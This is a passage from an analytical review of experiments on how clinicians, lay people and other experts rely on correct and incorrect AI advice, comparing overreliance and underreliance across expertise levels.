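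The radiologists did 40.1% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 37.5% better, so by that measure expertise gave no protection. But when the advice was wrong, the radiologists were less likely than the other physicians to get both cases wrong (27.5% against 41.7%) and more likely to get both right (28.3% against 17.3%). These shares imply that the radiologists misdiagnosed about half of the cases with wrong advice and the other physicians about 62%.

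The two measures disagree because the other physicians were less accurate whatever advice they received. The experiment had no group without advice, so we can't tell how many of their errors the wrong advice caused. It does show that radiologists are clearly susceptible to wrong advice.

It also shows that physicians can recognize bad advice and still be swayed by it. The radiologists rated wrong advice a full point lower in quality than right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Yet wrong advice still made the radiologists' diagnoses much less accurate. They also thought less of advice when told it came from an AI, but were no better at resisting it than when told it came from a colleague.

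Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, also found that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. This doesn't rule out that experts were misled less often.

Experience may be less of a safeguard when the AI misses a finding. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed something. They read mammograms for a living, but knowing what a cancer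 looks like could not help them with a region they hardly looked at. The results don't compare experience levels, so juniors might have done even worse.

### How realistic are the errors?

The experiments differ a great deal in who took part and how the AI went wrong.

| Experiment | Participants | Source of suggestions | Wrong output | Readings without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Simulated AI | 12 of 40 images | No |
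| Gaube and colleagues | 138 radiologists, 127 other physicians | Human experts | 2 of 8 cases | No |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists | Commercial AI | False alarms on 10 of 20 scans | Yes |
| Rainey and colleagues | 54 students, 40 radiographers | Researchers' own AI | 9 of 21 examinations | Yes |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 residents | Chatbot-written estimates | About half | No |

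Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 images is far more than clinical systems make. Seeing so many errors may have made readers suspicious, so the experiment could understate how easily a system that is nearly always right would mislead them. But it could also overstate this. The first ten suggestions were all correct and no patients were at risk, so readers may have checked less carefully than they would at work.

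The aneurysm experiment's false alarms on half of the scans also look unnatural, but practice is worse in one respect, because most alerts can be false. Kim and colleagues consider a setting where 2% of patients have an aneurysm, and software detects 91.2% of those cases and correctly clears 83.5% of patients without one. About nine in ten of its alerts would then be false. A resident who saw mostly false alarms might soon learn to discount alerts, but a session of 20 scans gives little chance to observe this.

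Residents seem to change their minds much less when researchers don't plant errors in the AI output. In the study by Cîrlig and colleagues, ten residents rated 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw their ratings alongside the output of a commercial AI system. They changed 216 of 2,230 ratings, or 9.7%. Of those changes, 131 brought the rating closer to the expert panel's and 80 took it further away. Residents changed 27% of the ratings they had given a confidence of 2 out of 5, but only 3.6% of those they had given a 5.

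More than a third of the changes were therefore for the worse, but they affected fewer than 4% of all ratings. Seeing their earlier answers probably made the residents more inclined to keep them. The study had no senior group and no second reading without AI, so it can't show whether experience matters or how much of the change the AI caused.

An experiment with many planted errors measures how easily the AI's mistakes mislead readers, but not whether readers do better with the AI overall. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard method of two human readings, and correctly cleared healthy women just as often.

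### Do gain and harm fall on the same readers?

In the aneurysm experiment, the residents were misled more than the neuroradiologists. With AI, the residents' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, but their specificity fell. The neuroradiologists found 94% of aneurysms without AI, so they had little room to improve, and the AI's false alarms did not lower their specificity.

By a rough calculation, if residents used software that performs as Kim and colleagues assume on 1,000 patients, and responded to each right or wrong mark as they did in the experiment, they would find about six more aneurysms and make about 24 more false reports. This leaves out any aneurysms they would miss because the software had not marked them. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the harm of a missed aneurysm compared with the cost and worry of an unnecessary follow-up scan.

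Skin cancer research shows a similar pattern. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% but lowered their specificity by 6.3%. Expert dermatologists' sensitivity rose only from 84.2% to 86.3%, and their specificity held steady or improved. Tschandl and colleagues found that the least experienced clinicians gained most from good AI. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports that a newer system raised accuracy by 17% among the least competent of 41 clinicians, 12% among the middle group and 6% among the most competent.

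Other studies don't show juniors gaining more from correct AI output. In the radiography experiment, students gained no more from it than qualified radiographers did. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 physicians in Turkish emergency departments to look for collapsed lungs on 20 chest X-rays, then showed them the output of a commercial AI. Every output was correct, so the study measures only the gain from correct output. For small, easily missed collapses, the share of cases in which a physician recognised the problem or ordered a CT scan rose by 29.7 percentage points among general practitioners and 29.4 among emergency specialists.

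Both groups gained equally, but the general practitioners corrected a smaller share of their initial misses. They had failed to identify half of these cases at first, and with AI they caught 59% of the ones they had missed. The specialists had failed to identify 37%, and caught 79% of those. So the less trained group made less use of correct AI output, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply deferred to it more. These figures call for caution, because they include physicians who were unsure at first and already wanted a CT scan, and because 30% of all the paired answers in the survey contradicted each other.

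*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) is the largest direct test of who benefits from AI. It analysed how 140 radiologists judged 15 possible findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. The effect of AI varied widely between radiologists, but years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools before did not reliably predict it, alone or together. Radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict it either. Larger errors in the AI's predictions did make radiologists' judgements worse.

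Yu and colleagues also identified a statistical bias that could make weaker radiologists seem to gain more from AI than they do. A radiologist who does badly on some unaided cases through bad luck will probably have more ordinary luck when reading the same cases with AI, and so will seem to have improved even if the AI did nothing. Likewise, a radiologist who was lucky without AI will seem to have got worse. To avoid this, the researchers measured skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another. When they used the same patients for both, they found a strong but false link between poor unaided performance and gain from AI.

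This trap affects studies that sort readers by their unaided scores. Studies that sort readers by job or training are less affected, but they often have too few readers to compare. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found that less experienced readers benefited more in several studies, but many of the subgroups had only one reader. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung nodule detection, reports sensitivity gains of 17.4% for junior readers and 11% for senior readers. It warns against comparing the two figures because the senior one comes from a single study and researchers define "junior" differently.

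The null result from Yu and colleagues does not rule out that less experienced readers are misled more. Their participants were all radiologists, half with more than six years of experience, so they differed less in expertise than a first-year student and a specialist would. Yu and colleagues also looked for links between experience and the net effect of AI, which combines the gain from right predictions with the harm from wrong ones. A junior radiologist who gains a lot from right predictions and loses a lot from wrong ones could show the same net change as a senior colleague who hardly uses the AI.

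## Do chatbots and written AI explanations mislead lay people more than doctors?

The image-reading experiments compared trainees with more experienced clinicians but left out lay people, who can now photograph a mole and have a chatbot explain what it is. Wrong explanations mislead many lay people. It is harder to say whether they mislead doctors less often, because the largest experiment on the question gave doctors a task on which their accuracy was already so low that it could barely fall.

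### Four ways to explain a skin diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment in two parts in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first part, 623 people with no medical background read a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and tried some practice questions. Each person then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. An AI system gave its own verdict on every image. The researchers chose the images so that each participant saw ten right verdicts and two wrong ones, an accuracy of 83.3%.

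Participants saw one of four kinds of output. Some saw only the verdict and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the verdict, or three similar photographs from the AI's training data. The rest read a few lines of explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the verdict from the separate AI that made the diagnosis and told it to explain the reasons to a lay person, so its explanations supported that verdict even when the verdict was wrong.

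About half of the participants judged each image before seeing the AI's output, and the others saw the output from the start. The accuracy changes below cover only the first group, because the others gave no unaided answers. The first group's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% after seeing the AI's output.

| Output | Change when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) | AI accuracy needed to break even |
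|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

Written explanations produced both the largest gain, 13.4 points when the AI's verdict was right, and the largest loss, 21.1 points when it was wrong. People still gained 7.7 points overall because right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones five to one.

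If people kept responding to right and wrong verdicts as they did here, the AI would stop helping readers of written explanations once its accuracy fell to about 61% (21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1)). An AI that was right half of the time would lower their accuracy by about four points. But people's behaviour would probably change, since those who saw more mistakes might become warier. A worse AI might also make mistakes on easier images, which more people would have got right on their own.

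### More deference, but similar discrimination

The break-even point is almost the same for all four kinds of output. Compared with a bare verdict, written explanations raised the gain by a little over half and the loss by a little under half. People seem to have deferred more to the AI, with little change in how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones.

A rough signal detection calculation supports this reading. It assumes that unaided accuracy was 69.7% in every group and on both kinds of image. Under that assumption, people who saw only the AI's verdict switched to it in about 28% of disagreements when it was right and 21% when it was wrong. People who also saw written explanations switched about 44% and 30% of the time. They were considerably more willing to follow the AI (*c* was +0.33, compared with +0.69 without explanations), but both groups were poor at telling when it was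 right (*d′* was 0.37 with explanations and 0.24 without).

The difference between written explanations and bare verdicts is less certain than it looks in the table, because each participant saw only two wrong verdicts. The larger gain and the larger loss with written explanations could each be due to chance when tested separately. Only the gap between gain and loss, which combines both differences, was significantly wider with written explanations.

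This is still the most direct evidence that lay people judge an answer by how it reads. Sánchez calls it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested the idea directly. Xu and colleagues did not vary fluency by itself either, since a written explanation also adds content, but they did ask three dermatologists to rate the explanations. Written explanations persuaded lay people even when the dermatologists rated them poorly. When the AI was right, these explanations raised lay accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than poorly rated heat maps or sets of photographs did.

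An explanation could also support a wrong diagnosis with accurate details. In one case the AI called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation described the mole's two halves as mismatched. That was a reasonable description of the photograph and a real warning sign from the tutorial. A lay reader who checked the explanation against the image would have seen the mismatch.

### Lay people also rejected too much good advice

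The AI was right far more often than the participants, so their best strategy was to accept every verdict, which would have given them a score of 83.3%. Those who read written explanations scored only about 77%. On the same assumptions as before, they averaged about 1.7 errors in 12 images from keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right, and about 0.4 from giving up a right answer when the AI was wrong. Underreliance therefore caused about four times as many errors as overreliance, although the experiment has drawn attention mainly for the overreliance.

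Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the AI prevented. With its help, lay people's accuracy rose by 11 points on harmless moles but by only half a point on melanomas, and that half point could be chance. The AI mostly prevented false alarms, which matters much less than catching a cancer when someone is deciding whether to see a doctor.

### Did the doctors catch the AI's errors?

In the second part of the experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice tried to name the disease in each of 12 photographs. They could type up to three diagnoses in order of preference. The AI was right about 79% of the time. When it was wrong, its verdicts changed the physicians' accuracy by 0 to 2 points, depending on the kind of output, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

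Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the research, that "clinicians caught AI errors". Xu explains in the article that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's answer against it, while a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an initial opinion.

In this task, however, the physicians were usually wrong without AI. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and at least one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall (a floor effect).

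The physicians had few right answers to lose. Around 77 of them gave unaided answers, and each saw two or three wrong verdicts. If they were right 11.5% of the time on those images, they had about 22 right answers in total, or five or six for each kind of output. If they had given up right answers about 30% of the time, as the lay people with written explanations did, their accuracy would have fallen by 3.5 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The same rate lowered the lay people's accuracy by 21 points because they started near 70%.

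A physician could also replace one wrong diagnosis with another without changing the accuracy score. Nearly nine in ten of the physicians' first choices were wrong, so most of their overreliance, if there was any, would not have affected accuracy. The lay task had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to a wrong one lost accuracy.

The physicians used the AI's suggestions. With its help, they ranked the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time and included it among their three about 60% of the time. If all of the improvement came from cases where the AI was right, they added its correct diagnosis to their list in roughly 65% of the cases where they had missed it. They may have been much more selective when the AI was wrong, but to know that we would need a count of how often its wrong diagnoses appeared in their answers, which the accuracy figures don't provide.

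The coefficient of −0.349 in the paper's supplement doesn't show that wrong AI verdicts made physicians less accurate than they had been alone, although the supplement cites it as evidence that their accuracy dropped. It compares the change in accuracy under wrong verdicts with the change under right ones, and it is large and negative mostly because wrong verdicts brought no gain. The abstract also goes too far in saying that physicians benefited "irrespective of AI accuracy", since they had no clear benefit from wrong verdicts.

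Explanations seemed to affect physicians differently from lay people. Physicians gained 25.8 points from the AI's verdict alone and 17.7 when it came with a written explanation. This is the reverse of the lay pattern, but the difference could be due to chance. The confidence results are better evidence. With written explanations, physicians' confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. Among lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

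### A measure of deference that depends on ability

Xu and colleagues also tried to identify individuals who deferred to the AI, labeling participants "deferential" if they answered incorrectly on every image that the AI got wrong. Without AI help, deferential lay people had been right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for other lay people. The difference was larger among physicians. Zewe quotes Xu's conclusion that the people who could gain most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

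However, a person can get this label without following the AI. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two or three given images all wrong about 70% to 80% of the time, and so count as deferential. A lay person who ignored the AI would count as deferential only about 9% of the time. The label therefore partly measures how hard the task was and how good the person was at it.

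It also builds in a link with unaided accuracy. If all the lay participants were equally able and ignored the AI, those who happened to miss both of the images that the AI got wrong would average 58% across the 12 images, and everyone else would average 71%. That 13-point gap would come from luck alone, and it is larger than the 7-point gap in the experiment. This comparison is therefore poor evidence that weaker participants defer more, though they may well do so, and by the reasoning about rational weighting they should.

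### What do the medical students add?

The lay people and the physicians can't be compared directly, because the lay people distinguished melanomas from moles while the physicians had to name one of dozens of skin diseases. The researchers therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13 points).

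This is better evidence than the comparison with lay people, because the task was the same. Students followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong, which suggests that they defer to it more. It is weaker evidence that they are worse at telling when the AI is wrong. Physicians who know more skin diseases will answer correctly on more of the images the AI got wrong, and so won't be labeled deferential, even if they are no better at noticing its mistakes. People who said they knew more about skin disease were also labeled deferential less often, by 7.3 points, but this could have the same explanation.

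The adjusted results don't show deference falling steadily with medical experience, although *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes resilience as scaling directly with clinical experience. Compared with people who had one to three years of medical experience, the deferential share was 16 points lower among those with 10 to 20 years. But it was only 4 points lower among those with 5 to 10 years and 3 points lower among those with more than 20, and neither of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Scores on a short reasoning test predicted deference more clearly, with the deferential share 4.4 points lower for each additional point scored. General ability or care may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of medical training.

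### Seeing the AI's answer first

People who send a chatbot a photo of a mole usually see its answer before forming their own opinion. The researchers randomly assigned whether participants gave their own answer before or after seeing the AI's, so this experiment can test whether answering first protects people from wrong advice.

Participants who saw the AI's output first judged each image again with the output hidden. Their accuracy hardly changed, so the AI's influence seems to have lasted after its answer disappeared. But among both lay people and physicians, their final accuracy was about the same as that of participants who had answered first and then seen the AI's output.

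Seeing the AI first also raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points. For physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. Neither increase was statistically significant after adjustment. The 2025 version of the abstract reported that showing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. The later abstract, in *Nature Medicine*, says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", which fits the evidence better. Asking people to answer first is a reasonable precaution, but the experiment doesn't show how much it helps.

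### Doctors with more accuracy to lose

Two other experiments avoid the floor effect, and in both of them wrong AI output misled many doctors.

The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* all worked in dermatology. Of these, 43 had finished their specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after that. They answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, first alone and then with a chatbot's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone, almost exactly the same as that of the lay people judging moles, to 82.6% with the chatbot.

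These physicians gave up a right answer 35% of the time when the chatbot wrongly contradicted it, and switched to the chatbot's answer 64% of the time when it rightly contradicted a wrong one. The lay people with written explanations switched about 30% and 44% of the time. The physicians were better at telling right output from wrong (*d′* of about 0.74, against 0.37), but they were also more willing to follow it (*c* of about zero, against +0.33), so they abandoned right answers at least as often as lay people did.

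The tasks and AI systems differed, so this comparison can't show that specialists defer more than lay people. The 35% also comes from only 48 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 49%. But even 22% is well above zero, which makes it hard to argue that expertise protects doctors from a chatbot's errors.

The physicians had some reason to trust the chatbot's sources. The chatbot's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated the question thought at least one source supported it, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Checking the sources is a sensible way to decide which answers to accept, but it failed on the minority of wrong answers whose sources covered the right topic without showing that the answer was correct.

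The other experiment tested whether training in using AI helps. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive the chatbot's real recommendations, and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

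Physicians who received error-free recommendations chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors. The difference was 18.3 percentage points after adjustment. On a broader diagnostic reasoning score, which also covered the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the next steps, the first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%.

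Those averages include the three cases without errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered accuracy by about 29 points on the cases that contained them, or 37 points using the adjusted figure. Some physicians never saw the errors, because consulting the chatbot was optional and only about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. In the mole experiment, the difference between the effects of right and wrong verdicts on lay people was 23 points with a bare verdict and 34.5 with a written explanation. Physicians with AI training were therefore about as sensitive to the quality of the advice as those lay people.

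Like the mammogram experiment, this trial had no group without AI, so the 29 points combine the harm from wrong recommendations with the help that right ones would have given. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without eliminating it.

Doctors' ratings of AI output show the same pattern as their diagnoses. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians both trusted wrong outputs and distrusted right ones. They did so less with a system that used tools to support its reasoning than with one that reasoned only in text.

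### Failing to reject bad output and failing to get good output

All the experiments so far in this section showed users the AI's answer or had it ready for them to consult. A person who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms has to describe the problem, get a useful answer, recognise it and act on it. Any of these steps can go wrong, and not every failure is overreliance.

Lay people seem to have trouble recognising bad answers when they have nothing to check them against. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated medical answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They found low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers, and were about as willing to act on them. High-accuracy AI answers scored better than doctors' answers on most measures, so the ratings may have partly followed accuracy.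 Ratings are weaker evidence than decisions, because someone who calls an answer trustworthy in a survey may still seek a second opinion when their own health is at stake.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a larger trial, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. It asked them what conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

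Given the scenarios directly, the chatbots identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

Overreliance can't explain most of the 60-point shortfall in identifying conditions, because a user who passed on the full scenario and copied the reply would have scored close to 95%. The conversations suggest two other causes. Many participants left out details that the chatbot needed, so it gave them worse answers than it had given the researchers. Chatbots still named a relevant condition in well over half of the conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer.

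The first of these is a failure to obtain good output. When it occurs, the AI's accuracy *p* in the formula for assisted accuracy is the share of cases in which the user's own questions produce a right answer, which may be much lower than the model's score when tested alone. Lay people could therefore follow every answer they receive and still be much less accurate than the model alone.

The second is a failure to use good output, and it arises partly because users have trouble telling good output from bad. A chatbot may mention several possible conditions in one conversation, only some of them relevant. A user who picks a wrong one has both rejected right output and followed wrong output. An experiment that shows people a single verdict separates these two errors, but it removes the choice that real chatbot users face.

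Someone with medical training should find it easier to decide which symptoms to mention and which suggestion fits those symptoms. The trial couldn't test this because it had no group of doctors. Medical knowledge also doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will help. Doctors in another trial gained little from using one, even though it outscored them when it worked alone.

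## Do experts turn down correct output that novices accept?

Experts sometimes turn down correct output that novices accept, but few experiments compare the two groups directly, and much of the best-known evidence comes from studies that included no novices. In one of these, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, half of the 50 physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was only slightly higher, at 76% compared with 74% for those without GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

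The physicians may have rejected good answers, or they may never have received them, since the researchers, not the physicians, wrote the prompts when GPT-4 worked alone. The result also comes from an earlier generation of models.

### Security professionals and an algorithm

Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2019 paper as evidence that professional forecasters listen to algorithms less than lay people do and lose accuracy as a result. In its key experiment, 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 online participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and gave the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the EU by July 2017. Everyone then saw the same advice and could revise their answers, but some were told that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

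Lay people gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The professionals gave it little weight in either case. The two groups were about equally accurate when they thought the advice came from a person, but lay people were more accurate than professionals when both thought it came from an algorithm.

The accuracy result is based on only three events, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, which happened two days before the deadline. The professionals were also cautious about advice that didn't come from an algorithm. Two of the four questions, on the person's weight and on Tesla's car deliveries, were outside their field, so they may have been in the habit of trusting their own judgment.

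### Radiologists who underweighted AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a paper first released in 2023, tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays. For some cases, the radiologists saw an AI system's estimate of the probability of each disease. The system was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. (Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.)

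The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but not far enough, which the researchers call automation neglect. This can't be the whole explanation, because giving good information too little weight is still better than not having it. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

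Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the image, and a shadow on it leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the probability of disease at 70%. The combined probability should stay at 70%, because both relied on the same shadow. It would be about 84% if they had relied on unrelated evidence. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice becomes too confident. In the experiment, confident AI predictions helped and uncertain ones did harm.

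The experiment had no novices, so we can't tell from it whether experts are especially prone to this. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalysed the radiologists' data alongside a new experiment and found automation neglect in both, which suggests that the habit isn't limited to radiology.

Radiologists also seem to reject fewer of an AI's findings over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. They rejected 30% of the embolisms the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

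These figures measure deference rather than accuracy, because the researchers had no confirmed diagnoses for over 100,000 scans. Follow-up scans give only a hint about whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When a radiologist diagnosed an embolism that the AI had not flagged, both found no embolism in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have cleared the embolism.

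### Tutors and people with no tutoring background

In an experiment, Chen and colleagues directly compared how 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants judged tutors' praise. Both groups saw labels from GPT-4 that were right 80% of the time. The figures below for judgments made with AI are averages over four ways of presenting the label, with and without explanations.

| | Tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
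| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was right, without AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| The same, with AI | 18.1% | 10.8% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong, without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| The same, with AI | 69.6% | 79.6% |

Chen and colleagues call the share of wrong answers "under-reliance" when the AI was right and "over-reliance" when the AI was wrong. Both measures include errors that people would have made without AI. When the AI's label was right, the tutors made about 28% fewer errors than without AI, and the other participants made 52% fewer. When the label was wrong, the tutors gave about 37% fewer right answers than without AI, and the others gave 56% fewer.

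The untrained participants therefore followed the AI more than the tutors did, whether it was right or wrong. Neither group could tell the AI's correct labels from its wrong ones. By the same rough calculation as in earlier sections, *d′* is slightly below zero for both groups (−0.26 for the tutors and −0.11 for the untrained participants), while *c* is +0.46 and −0.10 respectively. The AI's mistakes fell on items that people found hard, where they had little reason to insist on their own answer.

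The AI was 80% accurate, so deferring to it more was the better policy, though both groups would have done even better by accepting every label. The tutors' caution would have helped only if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time.

The tutors may not have had much expertise. Their average age was 22, and without AI they were no more accurate than the online participants, who had read the same short guide to effective praise. They had no better reason to overrule the AI, so their caution seems to come more from self-belief, like that of the perceived experts in the personal-finance experiment, than from knowledge. The untrained participants' larger gain from AI could also be due to chance, although they were clearly more accurate overall.

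*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) similarly found that people with more investment expertise moved less towards an AI's advice on investment decisions, and felt less influenced by it, than people with less expertise. This was despite the more expert group rating the AI higher on moral trust. The analysis was exploratory, and how far people moved towards the advice doesn't show whether it was worth following.

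Professional training doesn't always make people reject correct output more often. In the collapsed-lung study, emergency specialists used AI to correct a larger share of their misses than general practitioners did.

### Skilled quiz players

Experts can also combine their knowledge with AI output well. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. In one type of round, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with their explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time, and picking a correct AI answer whenever there was one would have been right 77.6% of the time.

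The paper reports very low rates of underreliance (3.9%) and overreliance (1.7%), but these depend on how it defines the terms. In 998 cases, the team was wrong at first and at least one AI gave the right answer. Underreliance is the share of these cases in which the team kept its first answer, so switching to the other AI's wrong answer doesn't count as underreliance. In 820 of the cases, the team had been unsure of its first answer, and it is easy to give up a guess. Teams that had been confident kept their wrong answer 16.9% of the time.

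The 1.7% is the share of cases in which teams abandoned a right answer, out of 666 where the team was right and at least one AI was wrong. In most of those 666 cases, the other AI agreed with the team. When neither AI agreed, teams abandoned their right answer 12.9% of the time, though there were only 62 such cases.

Even so, these players told right answers from wrong ones far better than people did in most of the experiments described so far. The task probably helped, because a quiz player who can't recall a name may still recognise it when an AI suggests it, and can check it against the clues. The question writers had also chosen topics on which people and AI would have different weaknesses.

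It is less clear that better players were better judges of the AI. An appendix reports that high-skill players were better calibrated than low-skill ones, with a "gap" of 8% against 22%, but doesn't define the term. In the main analysis, a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. Strong teams tended to keep their wrong answers, weak teams tended to give up their right ones, and middling teams best balanced the two risks. This looks like a difference in how readily teams deferred to the AI, but with nine teams the evidence is at most suggestive, and the weaker teams also got first choice of AI partners.

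### What does a needless override cost?

The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled suggest that people lost more right answers by rejecting correct AI advice than by following wrong advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of cases it was right and disagreed with the person, who adopted its answer only 34% of the time, so needless overrides lost about 14 right answers in every 100 cases. The AI wrongly contradicted people in 13% of cases, and they kept their own answer in 80% of those, so following wrong advice lost fewer than three.

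People also preserved about ten correct answers per 100 cases by sticking with them when the AI was wrong. Their net loss compared with always following the AI was therefore three or four correct answers per 100 cases.

People seem to reject correct AI advice partly because they are attached to their own answers. Berger and colleagues simulated asking a second person who had not seen the AI's advice. That person sided with the correct AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who had to abandon their own judgement to do so. Similarly, in an experiment in the 2019 paper on algorithmic advice, before making any estimate, 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on an algorithm rather than on another participant, but only 66% preferred the algorithm to themselves.

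In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved modern chatbots. A 2025 systematic review cited by Gor and colleagues found underreliance more common than overreliance, though this varied greatly with context. Novices as well as experts can fall short of the AI, and in biology trials novices have scored below the models they used.

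This problem gets worse as models improve. A person improves on the model's accuracy only if they correct more wrong answers than they reject right ones, and a better model leaves fewer wrong answers to correct. The table below shows what happens to the invented novice and expert from the first section when the AI improves but their habits stay the same. The second and third columns are counts per 1,000 questions.

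| AI accuracy | AI errors the expert corrects | Right answers the expert loses | Expert's accuracy with AI | Novice's accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98 | 72 | 82.6% | 76.2% |
| 90% | 49 | 81 | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| 95% | 25 | 86 | 88.9% | 88.8% |
| 99% | 5 | 89 | 90.6% | 92.2% |

The expert does worse than the AI alone once the AI's accuracy passes about 84%. Beyond about 95%, the novice does better than the expert, despite being worse at spotting errors. Real experts would probably defer more as the AI improved, as the radiologists did with the embolism software, but they would have to do so quickly enough to keep up with its improvement.

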